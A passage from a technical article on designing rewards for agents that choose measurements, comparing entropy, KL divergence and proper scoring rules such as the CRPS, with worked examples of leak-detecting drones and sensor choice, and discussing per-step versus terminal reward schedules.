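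Changing to a logarithmic scale can even reverse the sign of an entropy-reduction reward. Suppose θ is now a leak rate, and the agent's belief about its natural logarithm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the median rate is 1 kilogram per hour. A sensor whose error has the same standard deviation on that scale reads 4 kilograms per hour, which raises the median to 2.

On the logarithmic scale, the agent's entropy falls by 0.347 nats. In kilograms per hour, it rises by 0.347 nats, because the same percentage uncertainty covers a wider range of rates when the leak is larger. The KL divergence is 0.337 nats on both scales, because a change of scale multiplies both densities in the ratio by the same factor. The choice of scale affects the entropy reduction rewarded for a particular reading, but not the expected reduction from a measurement.

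### Rewarding the average instead of the outcome

A designer can remove the luck of individual readings from the reward by using the expected information gain. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (Obando, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a camera with only one light detector. The camera illuminates a scene with a pattern of lit and unlit pixels and measures the total light that comes back. The agent chooses the patterns, and its reward is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the next measurement.

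In the test problem, exactly one pixel of the scene is bright. With four pixels and no initial clues, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. If the agent lights one pixel, it has a one-in-four chance of finding the bright one and gaining all 1.386 nats. Otherwise, three possibilities remain and it gains 0.288 nats. Its average gain is 0.562 nats. If it lights two pixels, either result halves the possibilities, so it always gains 0.693 nats.

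Obando and colleagues show that the best choice at each step is to light half of the pixels that could still be the bright one. With 16 pixels, this strategy finds the bright one in four measurements. A reward based on expected information gain is always highest for this choice, whereas one based on the actual gain would sometimes be higher for lighting a single pixel, only because the agent had guessed well.

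The expected gain is costly to calculate because it requires an average over every possible reading. Obando and colleagues suggest using the actual gain as an approximation when that average is out of reach. There is an exact shortcut when the belief and the noise are normal and the reading is a linear function of θ plus noise:

expected information gain = ½ ln(1 + v/s²)

Here v is the variance that the agent's belief implies for the noiseless reading, and s² is the variance of the noise. Both are 100 in the pipe example, so the formula gives ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats. The designer can calculate this before the agent takes the reading, because the belief narrows by the same amount whatever the reading turns out to be.

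*Design of experiments for the calibration of history-dependent models* (Villarreal, Vlassis and colleagues, 2022) also uses normal beliefs. Its agent decides how to deform a material sample to learn properties such as its stiffness and the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. After each step, a Kalman filter updates the belief, which it represents by means, variances and covariances. The reward is the KL divergence between successive beliefs, which can be computed without sampling because the beliefs are normal. An earlier reward, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency index, required additional sampling to test the model's predictions.

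The saving depends on approximating the material's response, which is nonlinear and changes abruptly when permanent deformation begins. Villarreal and colleagues replace the response with a straight line at each step and add methods for handling the abrupt change. Any error in the resulting belief carries over into the reward.

### Estimating the rewards from particles

Many beliefs are too irregular for these formulas. A particle filter represents such a belief by candidate values θⱼ with weights wⱼ. Before the filter resamples, the KL divergence for one measurement requires only the old weights and the new weights wⱼ′:

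KL(bₜ₊₁ ‖ bₜ) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ′ ln(wⱼ′ / wⱼ)

The positions of the candidates cancel out of the KL divergence because the update does not change them. For example, if a reading changes the weights of two possible leak rates from 50% each to 20% and 80%, the KL divergence is 0.193 nats.

Entropy does not allow this shortcut for a continuous quantity. The density at a candidate depends on how closely the other candidates crowd around it, as well as on the weights. According to van Hove and colleagues, several earlier studies of gas and other emission sources nevertheless estimated entropy from the weights alone:

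H ≈ −Σⱼ wⱼ ln wⱼ

This formula gives misleading results after resampling, a problem that van Hove and colleagues credit Boers and colleagues (2010) with identifying. For 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the formula gives ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. If a reading rules out all but 100 and leaves those equally probable, the estimate falls to ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The filter then resamples, replacing each survivor with ten copies that each have a weight of 0.001. The estimate returns to 6.91 nats, as if the agent had learned nothing.

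The formula also does not account for the distance between candidates. One belief about the drone's source position might be spread evenly over the whole 330 by 330 metre field, and another over a 10 by 10 metre patch. If each consists of 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the formula gives both an entropy of 6.91 nats, although their true entropies differ by 7 nats.

Van Hove and colleagues instead use kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth bump on each candidate, scales it by the candidate's weight, and adds up the bumps to get an estimated density b̂. The entropy estimate is then

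H ≈ −Σⱼ wⱼ ln b̂(θⱼ)

Ten copies of a candidate, each with weight 0.001, add as much to the density as one candidate with weight 0.01. Copying the survivors therefore leaves the density unchanged, as long as the bumps keep the same width. Candidates that lie close together produce a high density and a low entropy, so the entropy estimate also reflects how far apart the candidates are.

Van Hove and colleagues report that their early attempts with the weights-only formula failed, probably because it did not capture the uncertainty in the set of candidates. They count the kernel estimate among the three things critical to their method's success, but it is slow to compute. They suggest a faster alternative that divides the possible values into bins and counts the candidates in each, although too few bins would hide detail and too many would make it slow again.

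If a filter discards the candidates near the truth and collapses onto a few wrong values, it produces a narrow density and a high reward. No entropy estimate can reveal this error. Van Hove and colleagues warn that rewarding information gain inherently encourages such a collapse.

Obando and colleagues describe a way to estimate the expected gain without working out the density of θ. It relies on the fact that mutual information is symmetric, so a reading tells the agent as much about θ as θ would tell it about the reading. This helps because a reading may be a single number even when θ is an entire image. The method has three steps:

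1. Draw one sample from the belief and treat it as if it were the truth.
2. Draw several more samples and work out what reading each would produce.
3. Compare how probable the readings are under the first sample with how probable they are on average under the others.

Without noise, the estimated gain is minus the logarithm of the fraction of the other samples that predict the same reading as the first. If half of them do, the estimate is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If none do, the formula gives infinity, so a designer who uses very few samples needs a safeguard.

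Obando and colleagues tested this reward on the problem with one bright pixel, allowing two measurements per episode and repeating the training 100 times from different starting points. Policies trained with 4, 8, 16 or 32 samples learned the best strategy at least as fast as those trained with the exact reward, while those trained with two samples learned more slowly. Sampling was easy here because the problem had few possible answers and the samples came from an exactly calculated belief. A particle filter tracking five continuous unknowns provides only approximate samples, and their errors would affect the estimated gain.

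## Why the rewards agree when the agent's model is right, and what each still prefers

A truth-based reward and a label-free reward have the same average if both come from the same proper scoring rule and the agent's model of the world is correct. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, supplied the idea behind this result. He defined the information in an experiment as the expected drop in the experimenter's uncertainty, without specifying how to measure uncertainty. He argued that the measure should depend on how the experimenter will use the knowledge. If the experimenter can list the possible actions and the loss from each mistake, those losses determine the measure.

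A scoring rule is a list of such losses, where the agent's action is to state a belief and the loss is the penalty it receives once θ* is known.

### The entropy that belongs to each score

As before, S(c, b) is the average penalty for stating the distribution c when θ* follows the distribution b. An agent that holds the belief b and reports it honestly therefore expects a penalty of

H_S(b) = S(b, b)

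This is the generalised entropy of b under the score S. Calculating it takes only the belief, because the average runs over the values that the agent itself considers possible. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) pairs it with a divergence:

D_S(b, c) = S(c, b) − S(b, b)

The divergence is the extra penalty an agent with belief b expects if it states c instead of b. For a proper score, it is never negative.

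With the log score as a penalty, −ln b(θ*), these two quantities are Shannon's entropy and the KL divergence. The CRPS is E|X − θ*| − ½ E|X − X′|. If θ* is also a draw from the belief, the first term becomes E|X − X′|, and the expression equals ½ E|X − X′|, half the average distance between two draws. The matching divergence is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions.

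The table lists several pairs. Fishkov and colleagues give the formulas for normal beliefs. The last column uses the drone's belief that a leak is 80% likely to be 4 kilograms per hour and 20% likely to be 1 kilogram per hour.

| Penalty | Generalised entropy | Normal belief with standard deviation σ | The drone's 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | Shannon entropy | ln σ + 1.42 | 0.50 nats |
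| CRPS | Half the average distance between two draws | 0.56σ | 0.48 kg/h |
| Squared error of the mean | Variance | σ² | 1.44 (kg/h)² |
| 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one | 1 minus the highest probability | – | 0.20 |

### Why the averages are equal

Suppose that a simulator draws θ* from the agent's own prior and generates the readings from the agent's own measurement model, and that the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly. Now collect all the episodes in which the agent made the same measurements and got the same readings. The agent ends every one of them with the same belief, b_T, although θ* varies between them. Bayes' rule calculates exactly how often each value of θ* occurs in this group, so within the group θ* follows b_T. The average penalty there is S(b_T, b_T), which is the generalised entropy of b_T. Averaging over all such groups gives

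average of S(b_T, θ*) = average of H_S(b_T)

The left side is the average truth-based penalty and the right side is its label-free counterpart.

For example, suppose a drone makes 100 flights, 50 over large leaks and 50 over small ones, and a single reading indicates the right size 80% of the time. The reading is "large" on 40 of the flights over large leaks and 10 of the flights over small leaks. After that reading, the drone assigns an 80% probability to a large leak. Its CRPS is 0.12 on the 40 flights where the leak is large and 1.92 on the 10 where it is small, an average of 0.48. The generalised entropy of its belief is 0.48 on each of these 50 flights, the same as the average CRPS.

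The equality holds for every policy. A policy chooses measurements based on past readings and never sees θ*, so its choices add no evidence about θ* beyond those readings. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) prove the result for whole policies in *Action-BED* and note that Lindley and Philip Dawid had earlier derived it for individual design decisions. If the agent earns a reward after each measurement, the equality applies at each step, so the average returns are also equal and the same policy maximises both. Subtracting the entropy of the prior, to reward improvement, does not change which policy is best, because every policy starts from the same prior.

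The two rewards still differ in how much they vary by chance. The truth-based reward depends on where θ* happened to fall, while the label-free reward is the average of that reward over the possible values of θ*. In the 50 flights above, the CRPS has a standard deviation of 0.72, and the entropy does not vary. A learning algorithm would need about 200 such flights to estimate the average CRPS with a standard error of 0.05, but only one to find the entropy.

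All this depends on the three conditions at the start, which can fail even in a simulator. In the 2023 carbon dioxide study, for example, the true fluxes did not come from the drone's prior.

The equality does not require a proper score. Properness adds a guarantee that a free measurement never hurts on average. After a reading, an agent cannot expect a lower penalty from stating its old belief than from stating its new one:

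S(bₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ≤ S(bₜ, bₜ₊₁)

The possible posteriors average to the prior, so averaging the right side over the readings the agent expects gives S(bₜ, bₜ). The expected entropy after the measurement therefore cannot exceed the entropy before it. The average gap between the two sides is both the expected drop in entropy and the expected divergence, so designers can reward either one, as they can with Shannon entropy and KL divergence. For the hundred flights, the CRPS entropy falls by 0.27, from 0.75 to 0.48, and the CRPS divergence is 0.3² × 3, also 0.27. A particular reading can still raise the entropy, which DeGroot calls a common experience in a later paper, *Changes in Utility as Information*.

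### From an entropy back to a score

Let p be the drone's probability that the leak is large. Under the Brier score, a drone that reports p honestly has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is the score's entropy. Its graph is an arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at p = 1.

Now suppose the drone always states 80%. Its penalty is 0.64 if the leak is small and 0.04 if it is large, so its expected penalty is a straight line from 0.64 at p = 0 to 0.04 at p = 1. The line touches the arch at p = 0.8 and lies above it everywhere else. The vertical gap between them is the divergence. At p = 0.5, the line is at 0.34 and the arch at 0.25, a gap of 0.09.

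The construction also works in reverse. If an arch is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downwards throughout, its tangent at the stated probability gives the penalties of a strictly proper score. The penalties are the tangent's heights at the two ends. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) sets out both directions using rewards instead of penalties, which turns the arch into a bowl with its tangents below it. With more than two possible answers, tangent planes replace the tangent lines.

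A designer who starts with a concave measure of uncertainty can therefore construct a truth-based reward with the same average. Some natural-looking measures are not concave. For example, the width of the narrowest interval containing at least 90% of the probability is not concave, so no proper score has it as its entropy. Suppose a drone assigns 95% probability to a leak rate of 1 kilogram per hour and 5% to a rate of 11. The interval contains only the value 1, so its width is zero. A further reading has a 10% chance of raising the probability of 11 to one half, which widens the interval to 10 kilograms per hour, and otherwise rules 11 out. The average width rises from 0 to 1, so an agent rewarded for a narrow interval would refuse a free and informative reading.

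Decision problems also define entropies. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that almost any decision problem can be rewritten as a proper score by taking the action that is best under the stated belief and scoring the belief by that action's loss under the truth. Suppose sending out a repair crew costs 1 unit, leaving a large leak alone costs 10, and leaving a small one costs nothing. The entropy is then 10p when the probability p of a large leak is below 10%, and 1 above that. A reading that moves the probability from 50% to either 20% or 80% reduces Shannon entropy by 0.19 nats on average, but it has no value for this decision because the crew goes out in both cases. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) attributes the converse to Frankel and Kamenica (2019): any concave measure of uncertainty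 that is zero at certainty equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem.

Lindley intended his information measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, accepted that scientists seldom have a clear idea of what their results are worth, but showed that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the decision is which distribution to report and the utility is the log score. An agent that maximises expected information gain therefore also maximises its expected log score, whether or not its designer intended this.

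### Where the CRPS and Shannon entropy part

Shannon entropy is the entropy that matches the log score, while the CRPS is matched by half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. An agent trained on the negative CRPS can therefore choose different measurements from one trained on negative Shannon entropy, even if both have perfect models.

Suppose a drone has enough battery to inspect one of two gas sources. Its beliefs about the two emission rates are normal and independent.

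| Source inspected | Standard deviation before and after (kg/h) | Entropy reduction (nats) | Drop in expected CRPS (kg/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 → 50 | 0.69 | 28.2 |
| B | 1 → 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 |

An agent trained on Shannon entropy inspects B, and an agent trained on the sum of the two CRPS values inspects A. The entropy reward depends on the ratio of the belief's widths before and after an inspection, so narrowing a belief tenfold earns the same reward at any scale. The CRPS reward depends on the difference between those widths, measured in kilograms per hour.

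Which agent is right depends on what the operator wants. To an operator adding up emissions, an error of 50 kilograms per hour matters far more than an error of 1. Inspecting B is more useful to an operator who needs a figure for each source that is precise relative to the source's size, because it almost settles B, while inspecting A only halves the uncertainty about A. If the operator cares only about the total, the designer can make the total the target quantity. Both rewards are then higher for inspecting A, because that cuts the standard deviation of the total from 100 to 50, while inspecting B leaves it at 100.

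Changing the units can also change what the CRPS agent chooses. If B were a position in metres, restating it in millimetres would raise its contribution from 0.51 to 508 and the CRPS agent would switch to B, while the entropy agent's choice would not change.

The rewards can disagree less when the target is a single quantity. For a normal belief, the entropies in the first table all rise with σ, so they rank any set of normal beliefs in the same order. Fishkov and colleagues observed this in data when they replaced the combined prediction of several models with a single normal distribution. Every scoring rule then ranked the predictions by uncertainty in exactly the same order.

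However, we compare policies by their average reward, and different rewards can then rank them differently. Suppose the position of a leak along a pipe is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the agent can use one of two sensors. The reliable sensor always reduces the standard deviation to 5 metres. The delicate sensor reduces it to 1 metre half of the time. Otherwise it fails, the agent can tell that it has failed, and the standard deviation stays at 10 metres.

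| Sensor | Average entropy reduction (nats) | Expected CRPS afterwards (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.69 | 2.82 |
| Delicate | 1.15 | 3.10 |

The entropy agent gambles on the delicate sensor, while the CRPS agent chooses the reliable one. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from 5 metres to 1 is larger than the rise from 5 to 10. The CRPS is linear in metres, so the possible 5-metre rise outweighs the possible 4-metre drop. An agent rewarded for low variance would have an even stronger preference for the reliable sensor, since the average variance is 25 square metres with that sensor and 50.5 with the delicate one.

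All proper scores agree in some comparisons. If one sensor is a noisier version of another, an agent with the better reading could imitate the worse one by adding noise. Extra information never lowers the expected reward under a proper score, so no proper score can favour the noisier sensor. Comparisons of this kind are associated with David Blackwell, whose methods Lindley contrasted with his own. Proper scores can disagree only when there is a trade-off, such as between two sources or between precision and reliability.

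### Label-free rewards made from a chosen score

A designer who wants a low CRPS but has no access to θ* need not fall back on Shannon entropy. The matched label-free reward is −½ E|X − X′|, and for a particle filter with candidate values xᵢ and weights wᵢ it is

−½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Unlike Shannon entropy, this requires no estimate of the belief's density, and it takes account of the distances between candidates automatically.

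Friedli, Gautier and colleagues (2025), in *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space*, choose measurements this way. They write the same quantity as ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx, where F is the cumulative distribution, and add a weight so that some values of x count more than others. Their data describe 392 molecules that change shape under light, each with a measured wavelength at which this happens. They want a model that is accurate for the 20% with the longest wavelengths. One weight counts only values above the threshold for that group, and another is a bell curve centred on the threshold.

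Each of the 60 runs started with 30 measured molecules, added more one at a time, and tested the predictions on 100 others. Under one rule, the next molecule measured was the one whose own wavelength had the highest expected weighted CRPS. With the weight above the threshold, this rule lowered the median truth-based score by about 25% compared with choosing at random. With the bell-shaped weight, a one-step-ahead rule that minimises the expected uncertainty over all the molecules lowered the corresponding score by about 15%, about as much as an established variance-based rule did. Both reductions were the same on the real wavelengths as on simulated ones, which the model fitted by construction.

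Under the rule that favours values above the threshold, the truth-based score is worst when the model places a molecule below the threshold that is actually above it. The expected score cannot single out such a molecule, because the model predicts that its wavelength is short. The rule mostly added molecules that the model already placed above the threshold. On the simulated data, after 20 additions, its predictions had the highest precision for long-wavelength molecules but the lowest recall.

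The CRPS is only one choice. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) derives label-free objectives for a wide family of losses whose best answer is some kind of average over the belief. The entropy for these losses has a formula, so the computer does not have to search for the best answer after every imagined reading.

In the simplest experiment, a learner reconstructs a curve from noisy samples, starting with 3 points and choosing 25 more. The experimenters judged the result by ordinary squared error and by a weighted version in which errors count exponentially more where the curve is high. The table shows the averages over 25 runs; lower is better.

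| How the learner chose its points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce variance | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted variance | 1.59 | 72 |

Each objective did best on the loss it was designed for. On plain squared error, the learner with the weighted objective did worse than random choice because it concentrated on the peaks and neglected the rest of the curve. The same pattern held on three real datasets (concrete, yachts and house prices). On the house prices, Huang and colleagues also tried a loss that penalizes large overestimates much more than underestimates, and the gap between the matched and mismatched objectives was often tenfold. A mismatched label-free reward can therefore lead to much worse results even when nothing is wrong with the model.

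If errors about large leaks count ten times as much as errors about small ones, the agent should choose its measurements as if large leaks were ten times as common relative to small ones. It makes this adjustment only when choosing measurements, and the belief it reports is still based on its original prior.

Tan, Du and Buntine (2023), in *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning*, apply the idea to classifiers that choose which examples a human should label. They estimate how much labeling each candidate example would improve the expected score of the predictions for a pool of other examples. One version uses the Brier score and another uses the log score. In tests on four collections of text, with batches of 5, 10, 50 and 100 examples, both versions ranked above the competing methods.

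The two scores gave similar results. On film-review sentences sorted into five grades of sentiment, the Brier version reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.385 after 500 labels, and the log version reached 0.384. Classifiers trained with the Brier version were the best calibrated on all four text collections. The choice of score evidently matters less here than in the curve experiment, where the weights made some errors far more important than others.

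### Unknowns that matter only indirectly

A nuisance parameter is an unknown that affects the readings but is not of interest, such as the wind when the goal is to measure a leak. A designer can include it in the reward, as van Hove and colleagues did for their methane drone, or leave it out by computing the entropy of the belief about the leak alone. With a particle filter, leaving it out means ignoring each candidate's wind value but keeping the candidate's weight. Truth-based rewards allow the same choice, since a designer can compute the CRPS for the leak rate alone.

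The choice can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the gas concentration is proportional to the leak rate divided by the wind speed. The agent's beliefs about the logarithms of leak rate and wind speed are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. On the same scale, the gas sensor's error is 0.5 and the wind sensor's is 0.1.

| Measurements | Information about leak and wind together (nats) | Information about the leak alone (nats) |
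|---|---|---|
| Wind | 2.31 | 0 |
| Gas | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Gas and wind | 3.12 | 0.79 |

If only one measurement is possible, an agent rewarded for joint information measures the wind and learns nothing about the leak, while an agent rewarded for information about the leak measures the gas.

An agent can still measure the wind when that helps, even if the reward leaves the wind out. After a gas reading, the agent knows that either the leak is large or the wind is light, and a wind reading would distinguish the two. The wind reading is then worth 0.50 nats of information about the leak, while a second gas reading is worth 0.02. But an agent that plans only one step ahead would assign no value to measuring the wind before taking a gas reading.

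The agent's belief must still include its uncertainty about the wind. If the agent treated its guess about the wind as certain, it would overestimate the information the gas reading gives about the leak, at 0.80 nats instead of 0.29, and would become overconfident.

Machine learning has a version of the same choice. BALD selects data that are informative about all of a model's parameters, while EPIG selects data that are informative about the predictions the user will need. Tan and colleagues attribute BALD's poor results in their experiments to parameters that hardly affect the classifications. They also prove that BALD and their own method both converge on the true parameters given unlimited data, if the model is correct, its parameters can be told apart, and some other conditions hold. Rewarding irrelevant information therefore wastes measurements, which matters most when the agent can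 take only a few.

### Rewarding correct guesses as a substitute for entropy

The equivalence also lets a truth-based reward replace an information reward when labels are available but the belief is hard to calculate. Satsangi and colleagues give the agent 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward for its best guess is the highest probability in its belief.

With two possible answers, the graph of this expected reward against the probability of one of them is a V. Shifting the V down by ln(e + 1), or 1.31, makes each straight arm tangent to the curve of negative Shannon entropy, at the point where the more likely answer has a probability of 73%. Everywhere else the V lies below the curve, by 0.12 nats at 50% and by 0.31 nats at certainty. The shift is the same for every belief, so it does not affect which policy is best.

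For n possible answers, Satsangi and colleagues prove that the gap between negative entropy and the shifted reward is never negative and never more than

−1 + ln(e + n − 1)

The bound is 0.31 nats for two answers and 1.46 for ten. For 50 answers it is 2.95 nats, about three quarters of the largest possible entropy, so it guarantees little when there are many answers. It describes the worst case, which occurs when the agent is certain.

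The approximation is also coarse for weak evidence. Suppose an object is in the left box with probability 60%, and a sensor indicates the correct box 60% of the time. After one reading, "left" is still at least as good a guess as "right", whatever the sensor indicated. The expected guessing reward therefore stays at 0.60, and the agent gets no credit for the reading, although entropy falls by 0.02 nats on average. After two readings, the expected guessing reward rises to 0.648, because the agent will switch its guess if both readings indicate the right-hand box.

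Satsangi and colleagues describe how to reduce the error to zero by giving the agent more ways to answer. For example, the agent could have an option to abstain, which earns the same reward whatever the truth is. This option adds a horizontal tangent at the bottom of the entropy curve, and an uncertain agent does best to choose it. Further options add more tangents, and the upper edge of the tangents approaches the curve. In the limit, the agent can pick any tangent, which is equivalent to stating any probability, and its reward is the log score.

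Deep anticipatory networks use two neural networks and never calculate a belief. The Q network chooses the next measurement from the history of actions and observations. The M network predicts the answer from the same history plus the new observation. The M network learns from training data with known answers, and the Q network receives a reward of 1 whenever the M network is right. Because both learn at the same time, the Q network learns to collect observations that the M network can use.

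In the shopping mall, the agent chose one of ten cameras at each of 12 steps to locate a person on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. A separate pair of networks handled each coordinate. In tests on 500 recorded tracks with several people, the method outperformed both random camera choice and an agent rewarded for having the person in view. A particle filter earned a total reward of 1.9 per track with 400 candidates, less than a third of the new method's, and 3.5 with 1,500 candidates, still less than half. The filter assumed normally distributed movements, so the comparison shows the benefit of avoiding a poor belief more than any flaw in entropy as a goal. In another test, the agent uncovered an image of a handwritten digit piece by piece and named the digit correctly at more than 10 of 12 steps on average.

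Rossa and colleagues extend this design to any loss. A design policy chooses the measurements, and an action policy produces the final answer, which may be a distribution, a single estimate or a decision. A simulator supplies θ*, and training adjusts both policies together to lower the average loss. This avoids the compute-intensive nested calculation of working out a posterior for every simulated set of readings, finding its entropy and averaging the results.

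If the answer is a distribution and the loss is the log score, an imperfect action policy scores worse on average than the exact posterior. Its average log score minus the prior's is therefore a lower bound on the expected information gain, and equals that gain when the action policy reproduces the posterior. If the loss is squared error, the action policy only has to learn the posterior mean, which is much easier than learning the full posterior. Rossa and colleagues report that policies trained on such simpler losses often gathered more Shannon information than policies that earlier methods had trained to maximise it.

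## Paying at every step or only at the end

The policies of Rossa and colleagues earn a single score, for the answer they give after the last measurement. A designer can also reward an agent along the way. If entropy is the measure of uncertainty, there are three common schedules:

- Terminal: no reward until the end, then H(b₀) − H(b_T)
- Incremental: H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) after each measurement
- Level: −H(bₜ₊₁) after each measurement

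The terminal schedule rewards the whole improvement at the end, and the incremental schedule rewards it step by step. The level schedule rewards the agent at every step for how narrow its current belief is. Truth-based rewards allow the same three schedules, with the CRPS in place of entropy. Terminal and incremental rewards favour the same policy, but level rewards can favour a different one.

### When the gains add up

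If entropy falls from 4 to 3 and then to 1, the incremental rewards are 1 and 2, which add up to the total fall of 3. The intermediate entropy cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. Entropy reductions therefore add up exactly to the total reduction in every episode, and so do reductions in CRPS.

KL rewards paid at each step add up to the KL reward paid at the end only on average. For example, a drone might assign equal probability to a large and a small leak, then take two readings that each indicate the right size 80% of the time.

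| The two readings | Chance | Total entropy reduction (nats) | Sum of the two KL rewards (nats) | KL divergence from first belief to last (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 68% | 0.469 | 0.274 | 0.469 |
| Disagree | 32% | 0 | 0.416 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 |

If the readings disagree, the drone ends with the belief it started with. It still earns 0.416 nats for changing its belief twice, which is more than it earns when the readings agree.

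Shen and Huan prove that the averages match for every policy when the number of measurements is fixed. The proof, which Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, set out in detail, starts by splitting the divergence from the prior into two parts:

KL(bₜ₊₁ ‖ b₀) = KL(bₜ₊₁ ‖ bₜ) + ∫ bₜ₊₁(θ) ln [bₜ(θ) / b₀(θ)] dθ

The possible new beliefs average to the current belief bₜ, so the last term averages to KL(bₜ ‖ b₀). On average, a measurement therefore raises the total divergence by exactly its expected KL reward. Applying this to each step gives the theorem.

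The theorem requires exact Bayesian updating and readings that occur as often as the agent's model predicts. Suppose the drone's sensor is broken and each reading is a coin toss, but the drone still treats it as 80% accurate. The readings agree only half the time. The drone earns an average of 0.345 nats from incremental KL rewards and 0.235 from a terminal one, although it has learned nothing about the leak.

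Shen, Dong and Huan (2023), in *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning*, use a truth-based version, which a simulator makes possible. Each step's reward is the change in the log score, ln [bₜ₊₁(θ*) / bₜ(θ*)]. The average of these rewards equals that of the KL rewards. In every episode, they sum exactly to the change in log score from the first belief to the last, so a poor approximation of the belief halfway through does not affect the return.

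### Which schedule is easier to learn from

An agent can learn better from one reward schedule than from another with the same average return. Under a terminal schedule, the agent receives a single reward at the end and has to work out which measurements contributed to it. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) compares this schedule with incremental rewards, given after each measurement, on a task in which an agent locates two hidden sources with ten measurements. Both schedules gave the same total reward for any given episode, but agents with the terminal reward often failed to learn at all, while those with incremental rewards improved quickly.

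Shen and colleagues found a smaller difference on a similar task. The two schedules performed about equally well in short episodes, but incremental rewards did better in longer ones, especially those with more than 15 measurements.

The terminal schedule can require much less computation. Shen and Huan give their policy the raw list of past measurements and readings, so the program needs to compute a posterior only once per episode, whereas incremental rewards require one after every measurement. The terminal schedule is therefore attractive when episodes are short and posteriors take a lot of computation.

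### Letting the agent decide when to stop

Cheng and Huan extend the theorem to policies that decide when to stop. The step-by-step argument holds for any belief from which the agent continues, and neither schedule adds further reward once the agent stops. The result also holds when each measurement has a cost.

With a fixed choice of measurements, the best rule is to stop when the reward for stopping now is at least as high as the expected value of continuing. In one of their examples, the unknown θ has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 3. Each reading is θ multiplied by a setting of up to 3, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the highest setting, the first measurement provides 2.20 nats of information on average, the second another 0.34 and the third another 0.20. If the penalty for each measurement is 0.25 nats, the agent should stop after two, and if it is 0.5, after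 one. In most problems the best stopping point depends on the readings, but here it is the same in every episode because the belief narrows by the same amount whatever the readings are.

An agent that learns when to stop can learn to stop too soon. Early in training, it chooses measurements badly, so it underestimates the value of later ones, stops before taking them, and never learns what they are worth. Cheng and Huan saw this with a mobile sensor that could take up to four measurements of a contaminant plume, with 0.5 deducted from its reward for each. The agent learned to stop after about 2.4 measurements on average. A second agent, which had to ignore most of its own decisions to stop during early training, learned to take slightly more than three and received substantially more reward. In one episode with the same source, the first agent stopped after two measurements with a total reward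 of −0.56, and the second took three and received 2.20.

### Rewarding the current level

Suppose an agent starts with an entropy of 4 and can follow one of two paths:

| Entropy after each measurement | Terminal or incremental return | Level return |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | −6 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 3 | −7 |

The second path ends with the better-informed belief, and the terminal and incremental schedules favour it. The level schedule favours the first path, because the agent earns the benefit of an early reduction again at every later step. Rewriting the level return shows how much more early reductions count:

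−Σₜ H(bₜ) = −T × H(b₀) + Σₜ (T − t + 1) × [H(bₜ₋₁) − H(bₜ)]

Both sums run from t = 1 to T. The first reduction counts T times and the last counts once. In a flight of 20 steps, one nat gained in the first step is worth as much as 20 nats gained in the last.

A level reward makes sense if someone uses the belief throughout the episode, or if the episode may end without warning. Suppose the agent's battery is equally likely to fail after the first, second or third measurement. The first path then leaves an average entropy of 2 and the second an average of 2.33, so the level schedule ranks them correctly. If the battery always lasts for three measurements and only the final estimate matters, the level schedule is a mistake because it also rewards the accuracy of earlier estimates.

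The same applies to truth-based rewards. The 2023 drone study uses the negative CRPS after each observation as the reward. This is a level reward, so it favours early accuracy as well as final accuracy.

### What discounting changes

Discounting, which multiplies the second reward by γ, the third by γ² and so on, also favours early gains. With incremental rewards, the path 2, 2, 2 yields 2 and the path 3, 3, 1 yields 1 + 2γ². With γ = 0.9, the second path still yields more, at 2.62. With γ = 0.7, it yields only 1.98, so the agent prefers to narrow its belief early. The 2022 study of two hidden sources sets γ to 1, so the agent maximises only the total information.

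In episodes of fixed length, discounting shrinks every terminal reward by the same factor, so the ranking of policies does not change. But if the agent can choose when to stop, discounting gives it a reason to stop sooner.

A designer who wants a discount for other reasons, such as more stable training, can change the incremental reward to H(bₜ) − γH(bₜ₊₁). The intermediate entropies then cancel again, leaving a discounted return of H(b₀) − γᵀH(b_T), which depends only on the first and last beliefs when the number of measurements is fixed.

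### Measurements that pay off later

A one-step agent, equivalent to one with discount factor γ = 0, chooses the measurement with the highest expected immediate reward and ignores how that measurement affects later ones. A terminal reward cannot guide its choices before the last step, because the reward is zero until then. Incremental and level rewards lead it to the same choices, because the two differ only by the current entropy, which is the same whichever measurement it chooses.

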